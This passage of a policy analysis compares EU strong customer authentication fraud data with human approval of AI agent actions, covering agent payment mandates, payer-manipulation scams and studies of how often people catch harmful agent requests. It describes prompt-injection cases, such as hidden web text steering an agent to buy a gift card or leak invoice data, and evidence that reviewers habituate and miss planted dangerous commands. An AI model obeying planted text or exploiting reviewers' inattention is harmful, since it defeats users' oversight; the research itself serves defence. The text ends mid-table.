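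Visa says its Visa Intelligent Commerce programme is still in development and deployment. The user approves an instruction with a passkey, a login key stored on their device. The agent then obtains payment credentials for a specific amount and merchant. Visa checks that the agent's request matches the instruction and that the merchant's charge matches the request. A separate scheme identifies the software. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a merchant can verify that a request comes from an approved agent and that nobody has changed it. This helps keep out malicious bots, but an approved agent can still order the wrong thing.

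These designs are good at showing that a payment matches what the user signed, but much weaker at showing that the user signed what they had asked for. AP2's agent writes the mandate after working out what the user wants, and the specification leaves open how the agent works this out. If a user asks for trainers in size 8, the agent enters size 9 and the user signs without noticing, every later check will succeed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) concludes that mandates are strong evidence for the facts they contain, but "do not show that the signed cart matched the person's request". A security analysis of AP2, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), likewise does not assume that the limits in a mandate faithfully represent the user's intent. *Signed but Unbound* cites earlier research showing that the signatures can also leave out the context in which the agent wrote the mandate, so an investigator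 might not be able to reconstruct the error.

The confirmation screen is another weak point. AP2's mandates are meant to serve in a dispute as evidence of what the user saw, but they can do so only if the Trusted Surface displayed them faithfully. In one of AP2's sample requests, the agent sends the text for the screen separately from the mandate to be signed. If the Trusted Surface did not compare the two, a user could read one order and sign another. The company that provides the agent may also run the Trusted Surface, so a regulator would probably want it independently tested.

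AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from manipulating an agent through the text it reads, and they accept that an agent may choose a bad product. Rather than try to guarantee soundness, they use the mandate's limits to contain the damage. A $200 limit works well for a pair of trainers, because the user can lose little more than the price. The migration script has no price, and the worst damage it can do depends on what the company keeps in the database.

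## Which payment fraud fell after the rule

SCA very likely reduced online fraud with stolen card details. Card fraud in Europe fell sharply in 2021, the first year after the deadline for applying SCA to online card purchases. The size of SCA's effect is uncertain because the pandemic was also changing how people shopped, and detailed statistics for the whole of Europe start only in 2022. Fraud through credit transfers has grown since then, mostly because fraudsters persuade customers to send the money themselves.

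### Fraud levels from 2022 to 2024

The joint report that the EBA and ECB published in December 2025 combines data from banks and other payment companies for six half-years. Total fraud rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024 (EBA, 2025). The value of payments also grew, so fraud stayed at roughly 0.002% of that value, or €2 in every €100,000. With this much rounding, even a rate that rose by half, from 0.0016% to 0.0024%, would still appear as 0.002%.

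The totals and rates for 2024 differ widely between types of payment:

| Type of payment | Fraud in 2024 | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | €2.5 billion | 0.001% |
| Card payments | €1.3 billion | 0.033% |
| Cash withdrawals | €136 million | 0.010% |
| Direct debits | €112 million | 0.001% |
| E-money payments | €102 million | 0.018% |

The fraud rate for cards is about 33 times the rate for credit transfers. This ratio doesn't measure the difference in risk for a private customer, because companies send very large sums by transfer with little fraud, which lowers the average for transfers. In France, fraud on the channels that businesses use for transfers was only 0.0002% in 2024, according to the *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the OSMP, the country's payment security observatory. The rate on instant transfers, which mostly private customers use, was 0.046%, close to the 0.053%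 for French cards.

The European card fraud rate did not fall between the first half of 2022 (0.026%) and the second half of 2024 (0.031%), a period when SCA was already routine. The EBA and ECB warn that some companies sent incomplete or misclassified data, and that readers should not compare figures from different editions of their report.

### Comparisons that seem to favour SCA

Within the EEA, card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of payments with it in 2024. When the merchant's payment company was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. Card payments to recipients outside the EEA had about 17 times the fraud rate of domestic ones, the largest gap of all. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be because SCA is not compulsory there.

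The 17-fold gap is a poor measure of SCA's effect. The gap was only tenfold in the 2024 edition of the same report, according to Payment Expert (2024). Revised data may explain some of the difference, but SCA probably explains little of it, since the share of card payments using SCA barely changed between 2022 and 2024.

Payments to foreign shops also differ from domestic ones in other ways, as the OSMP's fraud rates for French cards in 2024 show:

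| Where the payment went | Remote payments | Payments in shops |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.085% | 0.009% |
| Rest of the EEA | 0.284% | 0.019% |
| Outside the EEA | 0.742% | 0.109% |

Across all uses of French cards, the fraud rate outside the EEA was about 15 times the domestic rate. Much of this is because people mostly pay distant merchants remotely, and remote payments have more fraud everywhere. For remote payments alone, the ratio was about nine. Remote payments to other EEA countries had over three times the domestic rate even though SCA applies there too, so crossing a border also matters by itself. The fairest comparison in the table is between remote payments beyond the EEA and remote payments to the rest of the EEA, which gives a ratio of about 2.6.

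Even this ratio partly reflects factors other than SCA. Fraud in shops was also much higher outside the EEA, which the OSMP attributes to weaker technology, such as terminals that still read magnetic stripes. The EBA and ECB found that authenticated card payments to recipients outside the EEA had substantially more fraud than those within it. If missing SCA were the main reason for the gap, authenticated payments should have had similar fraud rates inside and outside the EEA.

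### How the choice of payments distorts the results

By contrast, credit transfers with SCA had a higher fraud rate than those without it. The EBA and ECB do not conclude that SCA causes fraud. Banks often skip it when customers move money between their own accounts or when companies pay through their own secure systems, and thieves have little to gain from either. Banks apply it to larger and riskier transfers.

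This is a selection problem. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 online card purchases of €100 each. Its software rates 80,000 as safe, and the bank lets them through without SCA. The software rates the other 20,000 as risky, so the bank asks for SCA, which stops nine out of ten thieves.

| | Rated safe, no SCA | Rated risky, SCA |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted purchases | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Attempts by thieves | 8 | 200 |
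| Thefts that succeed | 8 | 20 |
| Resulting fraud rate | 0.01% | about 0.1% |

SCA reduced the number of thefts from 208 to 28, but someone who saw only the last row would conclude that it makes fraud ten times as likely.

Selection can also make a useless check look effective. If a bank challenged every domestic purchase but could not challenge purchases from foreign shops, which thieves prefer for other reasons, the challenged purchases would have less fraud even if the challenges stopped no fraud.

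In French figures for 2025, SCA looks harmful or very effective depending on which unauthenticated payments we compare it with. The OSMP's *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* (2026) reports €83 of fraud per €100,000 of online card payments with SCA. The rate was lower, at €52, for payments that went through 3-D Secure under an exemption, since issuers exempt the purchases they consider safest. For exempted payments that bypassed 3-D Secure, it was €305.

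Thieves can also move to places the rule does not cover. If SCA stops someone from using a stolen card at a French shop and they use it at an American one instead, fraud falls by one theft in one group and rises by one in the other. The gap between the groups widens by two thefts, but the total stays the same. A comparison between places can therefore exaggerate the benefit of SCA even when the rule does stop thefts where it applies.

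### Card fraud before and after the rule

A comparison over time avoids some of these problems, but needs figures from before the rule. SCA formally applied from September 2019, but the authorities gave companies until 31 December 2020 to introduce it for online card purchases. In October 2021, the ECB considered it too early to draw conclusions for the whole market.

*Payment card fraud*, a 2020 Bank of Italy paper by Ardizzi, Bonifacio and Painelli, reports that the rate of online card fraud had already been falling in Italy and Europe since 2016. Part of any later fall might therefore have happened without SCA.

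#### Europe

The longest European series comes from card networks, which have reported fraud to central banks since 2008. It covers cards issued in the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), which is somewhat larger than the EEA. According to Electronic Payments International, card fraud in 2019 was €1.87 billion out of €5.16 trillion in payments, or about 0.036%. The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* gives the same rate for 2020 and 0.028% for 2021, the lowest since the series began. The rate was flat for a year and then dropped suddenly just after the deadline, which does not look like the continuation of a slow decline.

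Most of the fall was also in the kind of fraud the rule was meant to reduce. The value of fraud in payments made without the physical card, such as online purchases, fell by 12% in 2021, which accounted for roughly nine-tenths of that year's fall in the value of card fraud. Fraud with counterfeit cards in shops and at cash machines fell faster, as more terminals around the world began to read chips, but it involved much less money.

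The ECB's growth figures also show that in 2021 the fraud rate fell more for cross-border payments within SEPA than for payments outside it. Within SEPA, the value of fraud in cross-border payments fell by 16% while the value of those payments rose by 25.5%, so the fraud rate fell by about a third. Outside SEPA, fraud rose by 6% and payments by 21.6%, so the rate fell by about 13%. If the fall outside SEPA represents what would have happened anyway, then as a rough estimate SCA could account for somewhat more than half of the fall within it.

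But the result depends heavily on the starting year. Fraud outside SEPA had already fallen by about 30% in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most travel, compared with about 4% in cross-border payments within SEPA. Over the two years, the value of fraud fell more outside SEPA than in cross-border payments within it. The ECB calls 2020 and 2021 exceptional years. Its data are good evidence that SCA helped, but they don't reliably show by what percentage it reduced fraud.

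#### France

The OSMP has a longer comparison for French cards. These are fraud rates for all card use, including shops and cash machines:

| Where the payment went | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | Change, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.044% | 0.040% | 0.029% | −34% |
| Rest of the EEA | 0.429% | 0.256% | 0.203% | −53% |
| Outside the EEA | 0.533% | 0.474% | 0.425% | −20% |

The same French banks issued all these cards, so this is a better comparison than one between countries. The fraud rate fell everywhere, but it fell most in the rest of the EEA, mainly in 2021. If the rate there had fallen by only 20%, as it did outside the EEA, it would have been about 0.34% in 2024. The actual rate was about 40% lower. For payments within France, the rate was about 17% lower than it would have been with a 20% fall.

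These are probably the best available estimates of how much SCA reduced card fraud, but they are rough. The domestic figure includes many payments in shops, where SCA changed little, so it understates the effect on online purchases. But any thieves who moved to shops outside the EEA raised the fraud rate there, which made SCA look more effective. The starting year was again 2020.

SCA also accounts for only part of the fall in online card fraud in France. The fraud rate for online payments with French cards was 0.124% in 2025, half the 2020 rate, according to the OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). In its report on 2023, the OSMP (2025) attributed the improvement in card security "in large part" to PSD2's authentication rules. But it links the latest fall, from 0.155% in 2024, to its own plan, begun in June 2024, for remote payments that bypass 3-D Secure.

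SCA does not apply to orders by telephone and post, but their fraud rate is a poor comparison for the payments it does cover. That rate rose from 0.271% to 0.322% in 2025, even though the value of fraud fell by 7%, because the total value of these payments fell by 21%. The OSMP attributes part of the fall in payments to new limits on their use.

A more specific example is phone payments in shops, where a thief with stolen card details could add the card to a phone and pay with it. French banks began to require SCA every time someone added a card, after the EBA and the OSMP reminded them of the rules. The fraud rate for these payments fell by two-thirds in 2023, by 22% in 2024 and by 43% in 2025. Growth in legitimate phone payments may have lowered the rate, but the OSMP attributes the fall to better checks when a card is added.

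#### Italy

Cologgi (2023), in *The security of retail payment instruments*, tried to measure the effect of SCA using half-yearly data from over 500 Italian payment companies, from late 2019 to late 2021. By the end, companies were applying SCA to almost half of remote card and e-money payments, up from 11% in 2019. Over the same period, the fraud rate fell by 52% for remote card payments and by 30% for e-money.

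Simple comparisons between payments with and without SCA showed little difference, so Cologgi used a statistical model to follow each company over time:

log(fraud) = a + x · log(payments) + company effect + half-year effect + error

The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, such as better technology, and the half-year effect removes changes that affected them all, such as lockdowns. The elasticity x is the percentage by which fraud rises when payments of one kind rise by 1%. For domestic remote card payments, Cologgi estimated x at 0.127 with SCA and 0.305 without it. The first number is 58% lower, from which Cologgi concluded that SCA reduces the risk of card fraud by about 60%. The corresponding figure for e-money is about 80%.

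The 60% is the gap between two elasticities, which also depend on how common each kind of payment is, so it doesn't measure a fall in the fraud rate. Suppose a bank applies SCA to 30% of its payments and SCA has no effect on fraud. A 1% increase in payments with SCA would then raise the bank's fraud by 0.3%, and a 1% increase in payments without SCA would raise it by 0.7%. The first elasticity would be 57% lower than the second. Payments with SCA were the less common kind for most of Cologgi's period, so the estimate probably exaggerates SCA's benefit.

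Cologgi also estimated that SCA saved about €25 million a year in Italy, assuming that the fraud rate would otherwise have stayed at its 2019 level. If the earlier decline would have continued without SCA, the true saving was smaller. The estimate also leaves out banks' costs and shops' lost sales.

#### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the SCA requirement after leaving the EU. In a survey by Barclaycard, which processes card payments for shops, nearly three-quarters of retailers said they had seen less fraud in the months after the requirement took effect (Sharma, 2022, *Online card fraud falls as a result of strong customer authentication*). This agrees with the European evidence but adds little to it, because retailers' impressions don't show how much fraud fell or why.

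### What this suggests for AI agents

The fraud that fell was mostly payments the customer had never asked for. A confirmation step for AI agents will probably help most in similar cases. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant, and hidden instructions on a web page make the agent try to buy a €150 gift card. If the purchase needs the user's approval, and the agent cannot give that approval itself, the user has a good chance of stopping it. The payment data give much less reason to think that confirmation would catch a booking for the wrong evening, because the user did ask for a booking and may not notice the date.

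The effect could well be smaller for agents, even when the user does not want the action at all. A thief with a stolen card number usually fails because they do not have the customer's phone, so SCA works even if the customer does nothing. If a request does reach the customer, it stands out because the customer is not buying anything. An agent's user expects requests and may already have approved several that day, so an unwanted one is easier to miss.

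A law on confirming AI actions would also need better measurement than SCA had. The ECB notes that the EBA specified the detailed fraud statistics only in 2018, a year before the rule began, and that they did not cover every EEA country until 2022. A legislator could require companies to count agents' actions by type for at least a year before the law takes effect, along with the actions that users reversed or complained about. There is still time to do this for the EU AI Act's two-person check on face matches, which is due to start in December 2027.

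Counting alone would not solve the selection problem, since companies would still ask for confirmation mainly when an action looked risky. A law could introduce the duty at different times for different companies, in random order. Alternatively, it could let companies skip confirmation for a random sample of actions that are easy to undo, such as moving a file to another folder. The regulator could then compare similar actions with and without confirmation, which has never been possible with the payment statistics.

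## Fraud in which the customer confirms the payment

A thief who cannot pass a bank's security check can still persuade the customer to pass it. This is classed as "manipulation of the payer" in European fraud statistics, and it accounted for about three-quarters of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. The British term, "authorised push payment fraud", means almost the same thing.

### How a bank-impersonation scam works

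Suppose a fraudster wants €4,000 from a customer's savings. The scam typically goes like this:

1. The fraudster finds out the customer's name, phone number and bank, perhaps from social media.
2. The fraudster calls, claims to work for the bank and says that criminals are emptying the account.
3. The customer agrees to move €4,000 to a "safe account", which the fraudster controls.
4. The customer logs in with SCA and types in the amount and the account number that the caller dictates.
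5. The bank's app shows both. They are exactly what the customer expects to see, so the customer approves the payment with a fingerprint.
6. The bank confirms that the code matches the amount and payee, and sends the money.

All the bank's checks succeed, as they do with a fraudster's false invoice. The bank would receive the same kind of data if the customer paid €4,000 to a new builder. The only difference is the customer's false belief about the account. The bank could ask whether somebody told the customer to make the payment, but the caller can coach the customer to say no.

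Someone who sees more than the payment details can sometimes recognise a scam. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 by chip and PIN. In April 2025 they went to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the two people in the van.

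An opinion by the EBA (2024), published that April, describes three kinds of fraud that emerged or spread after SCA:

- **Manipulation of the payer.** The customer enters and approves the payment, as in the example above. Companies face a version called CEO fraud, in which an employee pays after a call or email that seems to come from a senior manager.
- **A mixed scam.** The fraudster steals the customer's login details, enters the payment order and then talks the customer into approving it.
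- **Compromised enrolment.** The fraudster registers a device of their own as the customer's second factor. One deception is then enough to approve many payments.

The mixed scam most resembles an AI agent's request for approval, because the fraudster issues the payment order and the customer only confirms it. Banks nevertheless often report it as manipulation of the payer and treat the payment as authorised, so the statistics on manipulation include some of these cases. The EBA and ECB now acknowledge that a customer can authenticate a payment without authorising it, which also matters for refunds.

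### How much it has grown

Manipulation of the payer rose from 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 to 74% in 2024, and from 55% to 71% of their number. The half-yearly shares reported by the EBA and ECB rose throughout:

| Share of credit transfer fraud | Early 2022 | Late 2022 | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2024 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By value | 57% | 62% | 63% | 67% | 71% | 76% |
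| By number | 43% | 47% | 48% | 61% | 69% | 72% |

Manipulation's share rose mainly because manipulation itself grew. The value of fraudulent credit transfers rose by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion. Manipulation therefore grew by roughly €500 million, to about €1.85 billion, while all other credit transfer fraud fell only slightly.

Manipulation of the payer made up about 9% of remote card fraud by value and 2% by number of payments, probably because stolen card details still worked on purchases without SCA. Card fraud also offers less reward for the effort of deceiving people one at a time, since the average fraudulent card payment was €76, compared with €2,155 for a fraudulent credit transfer.

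The 9% probably understates how much card fraud involves deception. If a fraudster tricks a customer into reading out a one-time code and then uses it, the fraudster has issued the payment order, so it would not normally count as manipulation of the payer. UK Finance says criminals commonly obtain codes this way, to buy something or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet.

### Whether SCA pushed criminals towards deception

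The EBA argues that fraudsters adapted because SCA worked against stolen credentials. The contrast between cards and credit transfers supports this. Deception is common in credit transfer fraud but rare in card fraud, where stolen details often still work.

The timing fits less well. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of credit transfers with SCA hardly changed, staying at 70% to 72% by number, while manipulation grew rapidly. Criminals may have needed a few years to adapt, but British figures also give little sign of a simple switch. These are UK Finance's figures for losses on British cards and accounts:

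| Year | Remote purchases with stolen card details | Authorised push payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £452.6 million | £420.7 million |
| 2021 | £412.5 million | £583.2 million |
| 2022 | £395.7 million | £485.2 million |
| 2023 | £360.5 million | £459.7 million |
| 2024 | £412.5 million | £484.0 million |
| 2025 | £423.5 million | £576.4 million |

If criminals had switched from stolen cards to deception, card fraud should have fallen as fraud by deception rose. In the table, that happened only in 2021, during the pandemic and before Britain's March 2022 deadline for SCA on online card purchases. Both kinds of fraud fell in the next two years and rose in the two after that. But British banks were also introducing payee name checks and refunding some victims, which may have hidden some switching.

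The types of scam that grew also suggest other causes. Losses from bank and police impersonation fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020, even though a thief with stolen bank details could easily turn to impersonating the bank. Losses from investment scams rose by 40% to £221.5 million, and losses from scams involving goods that never arrive rose by 20% to £118.1 million, both records. In these scams, victims usually pay the person they meant to pay. Some of the investment losses date from earlier years, because victims can take a long time to realise they have been scammed.

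Fraudsters can easily find such victims on social media. About 66% of British cases in 2025 started online, but these accounted for 32% of losses. Phone calls and texts started 17% of cases and accounted for 28% of losses. UK Finance's figures rely on victims' reports, and it has an interest in emphasising technology companies' role because it is campaigning for them to share the cost of fraud.

AI may also be making deception easier. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a week-long experiment in which people chatted with a human and with a language model posing as one. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, a significantly higher share than complied with the human's.

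Instant transfers also help fraudsters, because the money arrives within ten seconds and the bank has little chance of getting it back. In early 2022, according to the EBA, instant transfers had about ten times the fraud rate of ordinary ones. This is partly because companies use instant transfers less. From 2022 to 2024, the number of fraudulent instant transfers grew by 175%, faster than the 98% growth in all instant transfers, but the value of the fraud grew more slowly than the value of the payments.

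Countries without SCA would provide a better test, but there is little evidence from them. UK Finance mentions efforts against investment scams "from Canada to Malaysia" but gives no figures. Its report also includes a worldwide estimate, which covers far more than payment scams. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells fraud-detection software, estimates that consumers lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025 and that losses had grown by 9.2% a year since 2023.

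SCA probably led some thieves to trick customers into handing over codes or approving payments. Most of the growth in deception would likely have happened anyway, and SCA did little to prevent it.

Fraud can also shift in response to other rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent review for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator. The review found that the regulator's scam policies, including mandatory refunds, reduced losses in their first year. Yet the industry total for scam losses rose by 19% in 2025. The consumer organisation Which? points to sharp increases in transfers within the same bank and to other countries, neither of which the refund rule covers.

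### When someone deceives the agent

Payment initiation services, which set up payments for customers to approve, already have this problem. In Britain, these services work through the open banking system, where authorised push payment fraud makes up more than two-thirds of reported fraud cases, according to Open Banking (2026), which oversees the system's standards.

With an AI agent, the fraudster doesn't have to contact the user, because text planted in a web page or email can mislead the agent instead. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A misleading note in a document causes the agent to put the full invoice data in its report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, as the user expected.

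*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such deception. The researchers gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, to do with AI agents that had been secretly compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed, compared with 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. Technical experts did no better than other users.

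The paper gives conflicting numbers for the size of these groups. If 60 people saw each of the stronger warnings, as one of its tables indicates, the alert outperformed the reminder by only three people, so the low overall rate is more convincing than the ranking of the warnings. Li and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious of an unexpected email but, after giving an agent a job, mainly want to know whether it is done. However, the study measured what people noticed, not whether they would have approved a specific harmful action.

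*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* measured approvals directly. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
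| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped considerably, but reviewers took twice as long and, at best, still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Real users would probably do worse, because they rarely see a harmful request and have less reason to expect one.

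There is also evidence that supervision can help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used web pages designed to manipulate them, for example with boxes already ticked. They also watched recordings of an agent using such pages and could stop it if they disagreed with it. The paper describes supervision as better in 14 of 16 tasks, but its figures show better results in only ten. Results were worse in two tasks and unchanged in four, where everyone already avoided the trick. Participants often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, without recognising the trick. They noticed somewhat fewer tricks than when they worked alone, because they focused on the agent's actions.

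Clearer displays can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### What the agent's operator can check

Banks cannot hear what scammers tell their customers by phone. British mobile networks now send banks some real-time signals to help them detect scams, but these do not reveal what the caller said. By contrast, the company that operates an AI agent can often inspect the web pages and emails the agent read, and compare the agent's next action with the user's instructions, before asking the user anything.

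*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes a data-tracking system that does this, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. In tests without the ledger, two agents carried out harmful actions in 110 of 240 attacked runs. When the ledger could block actions, that fell to 13, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240.

*Trident* (2026), which describes a defence built from three language models, reports that users would have seen the attacker's action in only 6.7% of attacked runs on one set of tests and 0.7% on another. On the first set, when the system approved all requests automatically, every successful attack was among that 6.7%. A person reviewing the requests could still stop those attacks, but only by recognising them.

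*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated real incidents involving agents and found the least harm when a defence either required confirmation or tracked the data an action would transfer. The researchers simulated the user who confirmed, and did not try attacks adapted to get past confirmation. With one model, confirmation also reduced task completion. Agents completed 7 of 27 tasks that required it (26%), compared with 94 of 234 without any defence (40%).

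The same work shows how software can catch a change that a user would probably miss. In one incident, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval depended on the tool's name, but in none of 16 when software checked at each use that the tool's description hadn't changed.

Agents' users also have an advantage over victims of a scam call, because no fraudster is on the phone to explain away their doubts. A law could use this advantage by requiring the operator to check an agent's sources and then tell the user where a request came from, such as an email from a stranger. This would depend on good records. In the data-tracking tests, the software detected 86% of harmful actions that depended on earlier steps when it had complete records, but only 64% when some were missing. Records are likely to have gaps when an agent uses tools run by several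 companies.

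## How carefully people check what they approve

Two numbers describe how well a person checks requests. The stop rate is the share of harmful requests they refuse, and the false refusal rate is the share of sound requests they refuse by mistake. Both are necessary, because someone who refuses everything has a perfect stop rate but also blocks every sound request. Someone who refuses at random, without reading, has the same value for both, so a check is only informative if the stop rate is higher than the false refusal rate.

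Companies can measure the approval rate much more easily, but it shows very little. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect checker approves 990 of them, or 99%. A person who never reads anything approves 100%. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, s the stop rate and f the false refusal rate, then:

approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − s)

When 1% of requests are harmful, the share of them that a user stops can change the approval rate by at most one percentage point. A user who stops every harmful request and wrongly refuses about 6% of the sound ones would have an approval rate of 93%, and so would a user who stops none and wrongly refuses about 7%.

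### Payment details and login prompts

Dynamic linking requires banks to show customers the amount and the payee. The best evidence on how many customers read these details comes from experiments, because European fraud statistics include only frauds that succeed, not those that customers refuse.

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied banks that text customers the payment details and a code to copy, in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008). *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) reports that the study's 92 participants missed 21% of obvious changes to the account details and 61% of changes to a single digit. The 21% figure is more relevant to real attacks, since a thief would rarely control an account whose number differs from the right one by a single digit.

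Alhanahnah and Chadwick's own online test had a much worse result. They paid people small sums to enter five payments and then confirm them on a simulated security device. Before the confirmation step, the software secretly changed one account number. Only 12% of those who saw the payment details on a display noticed the change. Many participants probably clicked through quickly to get paid, and none could lose their own money.

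*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports a far larger experiment, in which 8,958 British adults handled three payment requests in an imitation banking app. The requests were for a kitchen renovation, a second-hand laptop and a tax bill. One was fraudulent and had recognisable warning signs. According to instructions published by Open Banking (2021), participants gained or lost £1 of real money for every £1,000 in the survey.

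With an ordinary app, 22% of participants paid the fraudster, a stop rate of 78%. But they made only 57% of the genuine payments, a false refusal rate of 43%. They had been told in the instructions that some payments might not be legitimate, and much of their success came from the general suspicion this encouraged. A real bank would lose customers if they abandoned that many genuine payments.

Few people approve unexpected login prompts. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports from Microsoft's studies that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, which would still let a thief with 1,000 stolen passwords into about ten accounts. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, describes attackers who send hundreds of prompts in a short time, until the user presses "accept"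 by accident or just to stop the prompts.

### Habituation

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In Akesson and colleagues' experiment, text warnings about losing money reduced payments to the fraudster by 18% overall, but had no significant effect when the fraudulent request came third, after two earlier payments. Participants did become more careful without any added warning. In that group, 27% paid the fraudster when the fraudulent request came first and 18% when it came last.

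People do heed some warnings. In a large study of web browsers cited by Alhanahnah and Chadwick, users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Those warnings interrupt people when they are doing something unusual, whereas an agent may ask for approval dozens of times during ordinary work.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in real work by following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

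Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. They treat the drop in comments as evidence of less careful reading, but better code would also need fewer comments. Calculating a stop rate would require knowing which changes contained errors.

### Officials who oversee algorithms

Governments relied on human checks of software long before AI agents existed. Officials who review an algorithm's recommendations are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, even when other information contradicts it. They also sometimes overrule the algorithm when it is right, which raises the false refusal rate.

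Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they do harm as well as failing to help. His argument has four steps:

1. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that they mostly cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of human review nevertheless makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency adopts it.
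4. The mistakes continue, and the blame shifts towards the reviewer.

Training and screens that force people to think first have had limited success. Working conditions also make careful checking harder, since overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Green puts it in Hindi's *Green* (2025). He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

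An example illustrates the third step. Suppose a city plans to let software make 10,000 decisions a year, of which 100 would be harmful. If human reviewers stop 14% of those, 86 remain. But if the city feels reassured by the reviewers and uses the software for 20,000 decisions instead, then at the same rates 172 harmful decisions get through, more than the 100 under the original plan without reviewers.

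Green's argument is weakest on whether the check causes the extra use. Companies already sell AI agents widely without any general legal duty of confirmation, so a new duty could hardly be what persuades people to adopt them. The argument is stronger where adding a person makes something lawful that would otherwise be restricted, as under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means.

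### Approval prompts from AI agents

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 agent systems and found that most ask for approval of each command or call separately, while a few ask for approval of a whole plan.

The best-known approval rate is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users accepted 93% of its permission prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (about March 2026). In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither number shows that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which is more suggestive of how carefully they checked. They may simply have wanted something different, but they must have read the plans to know that.

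Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In another 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking for approval.

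To measure how often people stop harmful requests, researchers have to plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

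Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. The testers worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not damage anything they cared about, and people protecting their own files would probably do better. The decline during a session is more convincing than the exact percentages, because the testers had nothing at risk at the start either.

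Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the excessive actions and wrongly refused 5.9% of the necessary ones.

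Some of the seven actions were fairly harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, the stop rate would have been about 68%.

These results are easier to compare alongside how common the harmful requests were. The table also includes the experiment with 80 volunteers from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*:

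| Study | Harmful requests | Stop rate | False refusal rate |
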